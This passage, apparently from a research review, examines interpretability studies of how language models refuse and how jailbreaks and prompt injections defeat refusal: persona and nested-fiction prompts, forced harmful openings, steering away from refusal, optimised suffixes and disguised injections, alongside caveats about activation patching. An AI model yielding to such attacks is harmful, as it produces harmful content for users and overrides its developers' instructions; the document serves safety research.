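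He et al. also compared the heads' combined value with a probe's estimate of the probability that a jailbreak was harmless. The correlation was 0.79 in Llama-2-7B and between 0.64 and 0.77 in the other models. Some correlation is expected because the team used the probe's direction to choose the two words, then used those words to choose the heads. An earlier change in the model could also affect both measurements without either causing the other. A more direct test would be to replace the heads' outputs during a jailbreak with their outputs from a run in which the model refused, then grade the full replies.

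#### Replies that refuse first

Some replies in the study began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. In one example with a persona prompt, the refusal head in Llama-2-7B was strongly active at first, and the probe classified the opening tokens as refusing. Both signals later weakened, and the model answered. In a nested-fiction example, both signals resembled those for a harmless request throughout the reply.

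A first-token measure would wrongly count the persona attack as a failure. Replies like this might also explain why the affirmation head's activity stayed near zero on persona prompts, since its activity before the reply may predict only how the reply begins.

Tracking the refusal signal through the reply shows when it weakened, but not whether the weakening caused the harmful answer. A head that promotes "Sorry" might become less active because the apology is over. To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the head active after the opening and check whether the model still answers.

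### Why the opening has so much influence

First-token measures work as well as they do partly because the start of a reply strongly influences the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* tested this in 2024 by forcing models to begin with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. The rate fell to 14.4% when the reply had to start with "I apologize", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot".

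About one in seven replies that opened with "I apologize" was still harmful. Forcing aligned models to begin a reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why safety training changes the opening of a response most. Fine-tuning on an example refusal raises the probability of each of its tokens. It pushes up each token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose a base model assigns the first token of a refusal a probability of 2% and the tenth, given the first nine, a probability of 90%. The push is then proportional to 0.98 for the first token and 0.10 for the tenth.

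The proof assumes that p gets close to 1 later in the reply. In the two Llama base models the team measured, p rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. Later tokens should therefore still produce a substantial learning signal. The argument explains why training changes the opening more than later tokens, but not why it would leave the rest of the reply almost unchanged.

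The same tendency to stay consistent with earlier text can sustain harmful text that appears later in a reply. Lyu and colleagues found that a reply could turn harmful even after a long refusal. This is another reason to grade the full reply, particularly when an intervention changes only its opening.

Models can also register harm late in a reply without stopping. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted assistant-start tokens into partly written replies and examined the activations there. The paper reports that harmful answers became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as the replies got longer. This fits the finding by Chua and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal directions were active while models wrote harmful answers.

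*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and trains models to write an assessment and a decision before they answer. This training's effect on token probabilities is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. In such a model, the first token would probably be a weak predictor of refusal, and patching near the decision would be more informative.

### Refusal during written reasoning

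Reasoning models also write a long text before answering, and what they write can change whether they refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five reasoning texts for each prompt and five answers from each text. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, taking into account whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was.

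Answers to the same prompt varied much less when the reasoning was fixed, which is good evidence that the reasoning affects the outcome. To find where in the reasoning the outcome was decided, the team selected prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning and regenerated the text from successive sentences. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. The team chose prompts with divided outcomes, so a typical harmful request may be less sensitive to the opening sentence.

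#### An effect that passes through the text

Yang and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the reasoning. The table gives the results for a steering direction calculated at the end of the prompt. When they kept the original reasoning, a direction calculated at the end of the reasoning did slightly better, reaching 43%.

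| Steering during the answer | Reasoning text | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

In the last row, the model's activations were no longer steered, but the rewritten reasoning was enough to make it comply with almost half the requests. A change in activations can therefore alter the written reasoning, which then alters the answer. An experiment that patches activations at the end of the prompt and measures only the next token would miss this effect.

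Yang and colleagues interpret the rise from 39% to 70% as evidence that the original reasoning reinforces refusal. This is plausible, but they do not report a test that removes the reasoning without also steering the model, so some of the rise could come from the removal alone. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made this model and a similar one refuse *more* often. The results need not conflict, because Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model already refused, which left no room for refusals to increase.

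#### Whether reasoning weakens refusal

In *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), turning on reasoning made all four tested Qwen3 models more likely to give harmful answers. In the 32B model, the rate rose from 7.6% to 23.1%. In Qwen3-4B, harmful and harmless requests remained easy to distinguish from the model's activations during reasoning, but the activations for refused requests overlapped with those for answered ones.

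This appears to conflict with the finding by Yin and colleagues that the refusal signal stays high for most of the reasoning and collapses only at the end. The two teams studied different models, and their probes measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary chat replies, so a high score could partly reflect recognition of harm, which Yan and colleagues also found to survive. Yan and colleagues compared refused harmful requests with answered ones, which isolates refusal better, but they averaged over many reasoning tokens and could have missed a brief signal.

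Not every model's refusal score collapses at the end, either. Yin and colleagues found that it dropped little or not at all in better-aligned reasoning models, and rose in some of them. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) describes a more gradual process, in which longer reasoning dilutes the refusal signal.

Yan and colleagues tested a possible cause by removing attention heads that focus on the empty reasoning section when reasoning is turned off. This lowered a probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did. But they measured only the probe's score, so the test does not establish that these heads affect whether the model gives a harmful answer.

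### Intervening on harmful answers

Most of these experiments change refusal and infer its effect on harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, instead looked for the weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of three models and gave each weight a score:

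score = W × ∂L/∂W

Here W is the weight and L is a loss that rises when the harmful answer becomes less likely. If W is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, the score is −0.1. Setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1, making the harmful answer less likely.

The team zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. They then tested the models on new harmful requests with several kinds of jailbreak. The grader gave high scores only to replies that provided specific, relevant harmful information, so vague agreement would score low.

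Harmfulness fell sharply in all three models. Even when the reply had to begin with a harmful opening, the edited models went back to refusing. With refusal also disabled, the models often produced incoherent text rather than usable harmful answers. A search for refusal phrases would count that text as a failure to refuse and miss the fall in harmful content.

Removing random weights of similar size, or the next-ranked weights, did not have the same effect. Removing weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers about unrelated subjects. The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, so the edit did not work simply by removing knowledge about harm.

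Some of the reduction came from extra refusals, since the edited models also refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. But extra refusals cannot explain the reduction in the test with refusal disabled. General damage to the models is also an unlikely explanation, because performance on most ordinary tasks changed little, though instruction-following got worse. Still, the incoherent replies could mean that the edit damaged the models' ability to write about these subjects at all.

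Orgad and colleagues describe the weights as necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, because writing an answer also requires general language abilities. Their edit applies to every prompt, so researchers cannot use it to identify which activations a particular jailbreak changed. To connect the weights to those activations, researchers could patch the jailbreak's effects in the edited and unedited models and compare the full answers.

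## What patching experiments can get wrong

An experiment that grades complete answers can still support the wrong account of how a jailbreak works. The patch may restore refusal through a mechanism that the unpatched model never uses, or other components may hide the patch's effect. Researchers have mostly studied these problems on simple tasks, such as completing a sentence with one of two names, where they already partly understand how the model finds the answer. They know less about how often these problems affect experiments on refusal.

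### Activations the model never produces

A patch that replaces part of an activation combines two activations, and the result may be unlike anything the model computes by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose all of a layer's normal activations lie within 1 unit of (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 units from its centre.

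Grant and colleagues found that several common methods, including patching along an average difference and replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, produce activations that differ from normal ones. They also point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15.

Grant and colleagues call an unusual activation harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, so that it has no effect on the output. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a route the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. A researcher who only wants to show that an edit can stop a jailbreak may not care which route it takes. But a refusal produced by a hidden pathway is not evidence that the jailbreak works by changing the edited activation.

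#### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching along one direction can activate such a pathway. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 3 in the refused run and −3 in the jailbroken run, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 in both runs. A high value would make the model refuse, but no ordinary prompt produces one. Whether the model actually refuses depends on a different component.

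A researcher now patches the jailbroken run along the diagonal direction, (1, 1). The two activations differ by (6, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (3, 3). Adding it to the jailbroken activation, (−3, 0), gives (0, 3). The second number is now high, so the model refuses, although neither number contributed to the original refusal.

Patching either number alone would have no effect, because later layers don't use the first number, and the second is the same in both runs. Patching the whole activation would also have no effect, since it gives (3, 0). Patching along the diagonal direction has an effect only because it turns a difference in the first number into a change in the second, which later layers do use.

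Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real example in GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model has to choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the answer as intended. They applied it to the residual stream and to an MLP that seemed to contribute little to the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the other name on average.

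| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part later components ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part later components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, even though patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that later components ignore also eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, the effect remained after the same removal. MLPs are particularly prone to the illusion because they have so many possible directions. This MLP converts 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its internal activation have no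 effect on its output.

#### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, rejects the word "illusion". It argues that the check can reject a direction that everyone accepts, using a small network from Makelov and colleagues as an example. For an input x, the network has three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is the third value plus twice the second. The third value clearly carries the signal, and patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. If the part of this direction that the output weights ignore is removed, the same patch changes the output only to 1.8. This is an 80% smaller effect, so the check would label the direction illusory.

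Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels in this small network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating its hidden values can turn the "illusory" direction into the genuine one. They argue that this defence is less plausible in a real model, where the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the measurements. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that a drop in the correct answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% in the logit difference. The warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to the GPT-2 result. The model's average logit difference was about 3.5, so the patch probably moved it by more than one logit. Their criticism of a second experiment, on recalling facts, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues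 fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and did not test it on others, so it might only force one particular answer.

Researchers who reject the label can still compare the effect of patching one direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. If the first effect is large and the second is absent, they need further evidence of the direction's role. The rest of the activation may contain an opposing signal, which would be a real finding about the model, or the patch along the direction may have created a new signal.

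#### Looking for hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, researchers don't know in advance which successful patches use a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added such pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' behaviour didn't change, but some patches activated them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches depended on them.

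An obvious way to detect these patches is to measure how far the patched activation lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, does this with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags a patch as pernicious if the activation is far from normal and the patch has a noticeable effect. Among successful patches, the rule depends on distance alone, because they all have a noticeable effect.

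Liu and Chen found that distance from normal activations did not reliably identify patches that had succeeded through an added pathway. They scored each measure on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model and task. Distance to the nearest normal activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about pronouns, which is worse than guessing. Patches that used an added pathway were often closer to normal activations, perhaps because a pathway can turn a small change into a different answer.

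A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each patch but kept every later MLP neuron they examined within the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer. If most of the patch's effect disappears, that effect depended on abnormal activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It often failed when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

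Directions found by gradient descent were especially likely to use the added pathways. When the team trained DAS on the modified models for the pronoun task, between 81% and 100% of its successes relied mainly on these pathways, except for those that kept neurons within their normal ranges. In the original models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended strongly on neurons outside their normal ranges, whether the patches used whole activations, average differences or ordinary DAS.

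This is fairly reassuring for jailbreak research, which mostly patches whole activations or uses average differences. But the test would have missed nearly all pathways that work through unusual combinations, and Liu and Chen did not study refusal. Refusal directions found by gradient descent, such as those Wollschläger and colleagues found, deserve closer checking than difference-in-means directions.

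### Components that compensate

Ablating a component can have little effect even if the component matters, because later ones make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* described it for whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

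Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation makes the head look less than half as important as its direct effect suggests.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. It usually made up for only part of the removed attention head's effect, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by adding a fixed percentage to every result.

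Some of the compensation comes from normalization rather than from a backup component. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the smaller divisor increases the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect.

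#### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a later component that appears to "repair" the loss of an earlier one was often already active and working against it, rather than switching on when it failed. For example, the later component might contribute −2 to the output score in an ordinary run and +1 after an ablation removes the earlier signal. That rise of 3 could come from a backup responding to damage, or equally from a component that always opposes the earlier signal and therefore pushes less when that signal is gone.

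To distinguish a backup from a counterweight, the team changed the earlier signal gradually. A backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the signal at every level. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later directions tested responded roughly in proportion. Of these, 52 opposed the earlier signal and 16 reinforced it. The team selected the directions because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not be typical of other components.

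Ahmad and colleagues also explain why different kinds of ablation can give different results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 in the refused run and 3 in the jailbroken run. Swapping in the jailbroken value changes the activation by 2, while setting it to zero changes it by 5. Zeroing therefore pushes the neuron far beyond its jailbroken value instead of just removing the difference between the runs, and any counterweights respond to the larger change.

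Refusal may also have true backups. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* reports evidence of redundant features that stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. This may still be compatible with the counterweight account, because a sparse autoencoder sets weak feature activations to zero. A feature could therefore appear to switch on suddenly even if the signal behind it had grown gradually. Testing several strengths of suppression would help distinguish a sudden switch from gradual growth.

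A small effect from ablating one component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant. Researchers can keep later components from compensating by holding them at their original outputs during the ablation. They can also ablate suspected backups together, or use denoising instead.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a patch that works as intended may fit more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same answer through different intermediate steps.

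Méloux and colleagues found several subsets of the network that reproduced its output perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single subset. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. More than one algorithm passed every intervention test, and the same algorithm could match different sets of neurons. A larger model has far more possible circuits, and researchers can test only a few of them.

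Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its use. A pragmatic researcher might accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and makes it possible to control it, which could be enough for building a defence. But a patch that restores refusal may not show whether a jailbreak hides the harm in a request or breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing, because the result may fit both accounts. To decide between them, researchers need a test for which the accounts predict different results, such as the reply inversion task used for harmfulness and refusal directions.

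#### When the mapping does the work

To look for an algorithm inside a network, researchers must map the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. Under causal abstraction, the network implements the algorithm if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of an activation. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions in activation space.

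*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily flexible. Intuitively, this is because activations usually retain enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently flexible mapping can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and choose an activation that produces the required output, even if the network computes none of those variables.

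In one experiment, language models with random weights could not do the two-name task, yet with a flexible mapping, an algorithm for that task predicted the effects of interventions on them with 100% accuracy. Running the same search on an untrained model is therefore a good control. If the search succeeds there too, the result is weak evidence about what the trained model learned.

Most jailbreak studies use fixed directions, so this proof does not make their results meaningless. It does affect the interpretation of Kirch and colleagues' finding that edits guided by a small neural network work better than edits along one direction. The advantage may show that jailbreak success depends on non-linear features, as they suggest, but some of it may come from the greater freedom of the edit. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler mappings become enough for a perfect match as a model trains,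 so success with a simple mapping is more informative than the same success with a complicated one.

### Where an edit works and where a behaviour arises

Early research on factual recall suggests that the best place to edit a behaviour is not always its source. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact, then edited an MLP's weights to change that fact. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the same kind of edit could work even in weights where the fact did not seem to be stored.

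The subspace illusion offers one explanation. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is nearly equivalent to an edit that makes a weight matrix add a fixed output whenever its input points in a chosen direction. An edit can therefore create a new route to the desired answer instead of changing the route the model was using.

A more recent example concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text that gets a model to ignore its developer's instructions. It resembles a jailbreak, but the attacker's request need not be harmful. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-4B as its main model, in the role of a customer service assistant for a fictional company. In runs where the attack succeeded, the researchers replaced the activation at the last prompt token with the average from runs where the model resisted.

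In one set of tests at layer 24 of 36, replacing the full residual stream made the model resist in 90.5% of cases. Replacing only what the layer's attention added, or only what its MLP added, changed 21.4% of the replies in each case, so most of the signal came from earlier layers. Full patches at layers 28, 32 and 36 still worked in 86% to 89% of cases, which is expected if the signal stays in the residual stream. Wen and colleagues therefore describe layer 24 as a point of leverage, not the place where the model first computes whether to comply.

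### Controls that narrow the explanations

Wen and colleagues also ran unusually thorough controls. In one set, they used disguised attacks, which hide the injected instruction in a story, a roleplay or separate sentences. They patched layer 30 with four different replacements.

| Replacement activation | Model resists | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average for direct attacks that the model resisted | 96.5% | The patch carries a signal to resist |
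| Average for benign requests | 42.1% | Removing signs of the attack is enough |
| Average for disguised attacks that succeeded | 0% | Any average over many prompts is enough |
| Random vector with a matched length | 0% | Any equally large disturbance is enough |

The random vector rules out the crudest explanation, but the benign average is a stricter control. It made the model resist in 42.1% of cases without using any state from a resisted attack, so the signal to resist accounts for about 54 of the 96.5 percentage points. The control mattered even more in Kwon's jailbreak experiment, where the benign average restored refusal as often as the harmful one.

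A random control can also show that a high success rate means little. The table shows the effect of patches at several layers on two public sets of attacks, comparing the average for resisted attacks with a random change of the same size at the same layer.

| Layer | BIPIA, resisted average | BIPIA, random | Gandalf, resisted average | Gandalf, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30.4% | 34.8% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
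| 24 | 69.6% | 13.0% | 65.9% | 31.8% |
| 28 | 65.2% | 26.1% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| 36 | 60.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 56.8% |

Compared with the random columns, the resisted average has its largest advantage at layer 24 and none by layer 36. Without that comparison, layers 24 to 36 would look similar. The samples are small, with 23 attacks from BIPIA and 44 from Gandalf, so modest differences between layers mean little. The control must also use the same layer as the patch, because the effect of a random change varies so much with depth.

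In another experiment, the attackers' instructions were inside documents on 300 topics. Patching the last layer with the average activation from resisted attacks made the model resist in 43.3% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Wen and colleagues suggest that the average mostly reflected the mix of topics. When they used an average from direct attacks on a smaller set of documents, the rate at layer 24 was 95.5%. The two sets of documents differ, but the result suggests that the first patch failed because of the average it used, not because the layer was unimportant.

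#### Prompts near the border

Wen and colleagues also tested prompts that the model sometimes complied with and sometimes resisted, depending on how the software picked tokens. Patching layer 24 with the average activation from resisted attacks raised the probability of resisting from 0.57 to 0.93. The average from successful attacks left it at 0.54, while a random vector lowered it to 0.15. General disruption would therefore have worked against the reported effect in this test.

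The team says this rules out differences in the prompts' content, which is a little too strong. A given prompt produces the same activation at its last token whether the model later complies or resists, because sampling of the reply has not started, so the replacement activations must have come from other prompts. But an activation from a resisted attack with matching content raised the probability to 0.87, so a difference in topic is an unlikely explanation.

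#### Subspaces, components and new prompts

When researchers intervene on a subspace or a group of components, they should use a random control of the same size. Wen and colleagues restricted the patch to eight dimensions out of 2,560 and still changed 85.7% of the replies. A random set of eight dimensions, scaled to the same strength, changed 38.1%. The chosen dimensions clearly matter, but a comparison with no patch would have exaggerated their effect.

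For heads and MLPs, a fair random group should have the same number of components as the selected group, preferably from the same layers. A random group sometimes does nearly as well as the selected one, as in Weng and colleagues' tests of later MLPs.

Researchers should also choose components and settings on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. When Chowdhury and colleagues did this for attention heads and MLPs, the effects shrank considerably on new requests. Wen and colleagues split the resisted attacks in half, found a subspace from each half, and got similar effects when they tested each subspace on the other half. This shows that the result is not an accident of one sample, but it may not hold for other kinds of prompts, because both halves came from the same kind.

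Testing an intervention on benign requests shows whether it simply makes a model refuse more often, as steering did to Gemma in the roleplay experiments. Patching in both directions can reveal redundant routes that patching in only one direction would miss.

These controls cannot correct design mistakes, such as the inconsistent score in the study by Deng and colleagues or prompt pairs that differ in topic as well as in the attack. If a score measures the wrong thing, comparing it with a random baseline will not show how the patch affected refusal.

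#### Predictions from another method

Wen and colleagues also used their map to predict that if layer 24 contains information about whether the model will comply, a detector there should outperform one at the first or last layer. It did, scoring 0.993 compared with 0.888 and 0.892, where 1 is perfect. The layer 24 detector also recognised attacks whose letters had been replaced with numbers, whereas the layer 1 detector caught only 13.3% of them.

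The comparison supports the claim that middle-to-late layers represent attacks in a form that depends less on spelling. It is weaker evidence about causes, because a detector can use information that the model ignores. Also, the detector only had to distinguish attacks from benign requests, not successful attacks from failed ones.

### How far the findings carry

A successful patch is evidence about one particular setup, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses in its study of how models interpret conflicting cues in code. For jailbreaks, the usual setup is a short English prompt given to an open model with roughly 2 to 30 billion parameters.

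Changing only the prompts can greatly reduce a patch's effect. On the main set of attacks, which Wen and colleagues had written, their best patch made the model resist in 91.7% of cases. On more varied attacks from two public collections, patching in the average activation from resisted attacks in the original set made the model resist in only 18.9%. An average taken from the new collections did no better, reaching at most 12.2%. That was still much more than the 1.1% from a random vector, and patches before layer 20 still did almost nothing. The exact layer where the effect peaks is uncertain, because the 12.2% at layer 24 is 11 of 90 attacks and the 10% at later layers is 9.

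When the same model reasoned before answering, the best patch at the last prompt token changed only 21% of the outcomes. This fits the evidence that written reasoning can carry a decision from one token to the next, so that patching only the last prompt token is no longer enough.

A patch at one token also worked poorly in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best patch changed 6% of outcomes, compared with 4% for a random vector. When Mistral-7B acted as an agent that used software tools, Wen and colleagues patched the token where it began the attacker's action. At layer 16, this changed 28% of outcomes, compared with 31% for a random vector. The attack was easy to detect from the activations in both the reasoning model and the agent, but detecting it did not identify a single place to stop it.

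Model size alone may matter less. Wen and colleagues found late peaks in conventional models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and eight dimensions were enough to produce about 90% of the full effect in each of the three Qwen3 models they compared. These results give some reason to expect similar ones in moderately larger models of the same kind, but they are weaker evidence about models that reason at length, act as agents or use a different design.

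Evidence from commercial models is especially thin. Lindsey and colleagues traced one partly successful jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Chowdhury and colleagues measured activations in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama but searched for the responsible heads and MLPs only in the 8-billion-parameter version.

Patching experiments can also mislead when they use older attacks that newer models mostly resist, because the few successes may be unusual prompts rather than typical examples of the attack. Wen and colleagues optimised a suffix to make prompt injections more successful, but the injections succeeded 10% of the time with it and 28% without it. The researchers could still patch the 28 attacks that succeeded, but those cases show little about how a stronger suffix would work. The usual optimised suffixes also worked poorly on both models that Yeo and colleagues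 studied.

Training can change the results even when the architecture stays the same. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before and after instruction tuning. A classifier could already distinguish attacks from benign requests perfectly at the first layer of the base model. Tuning reduced compliance with the attacks from 65% to 28% and increased the size of the average activation difference between resisted and successful attacks at layer 32 by 74%. Two models with the same architecture and similar information about an attack can therefore respond to it very differently. The study measured activations without patching them, so it does not show that tuning created a new mechanism. Still, a map made on one version of a model needs retesting after further training.
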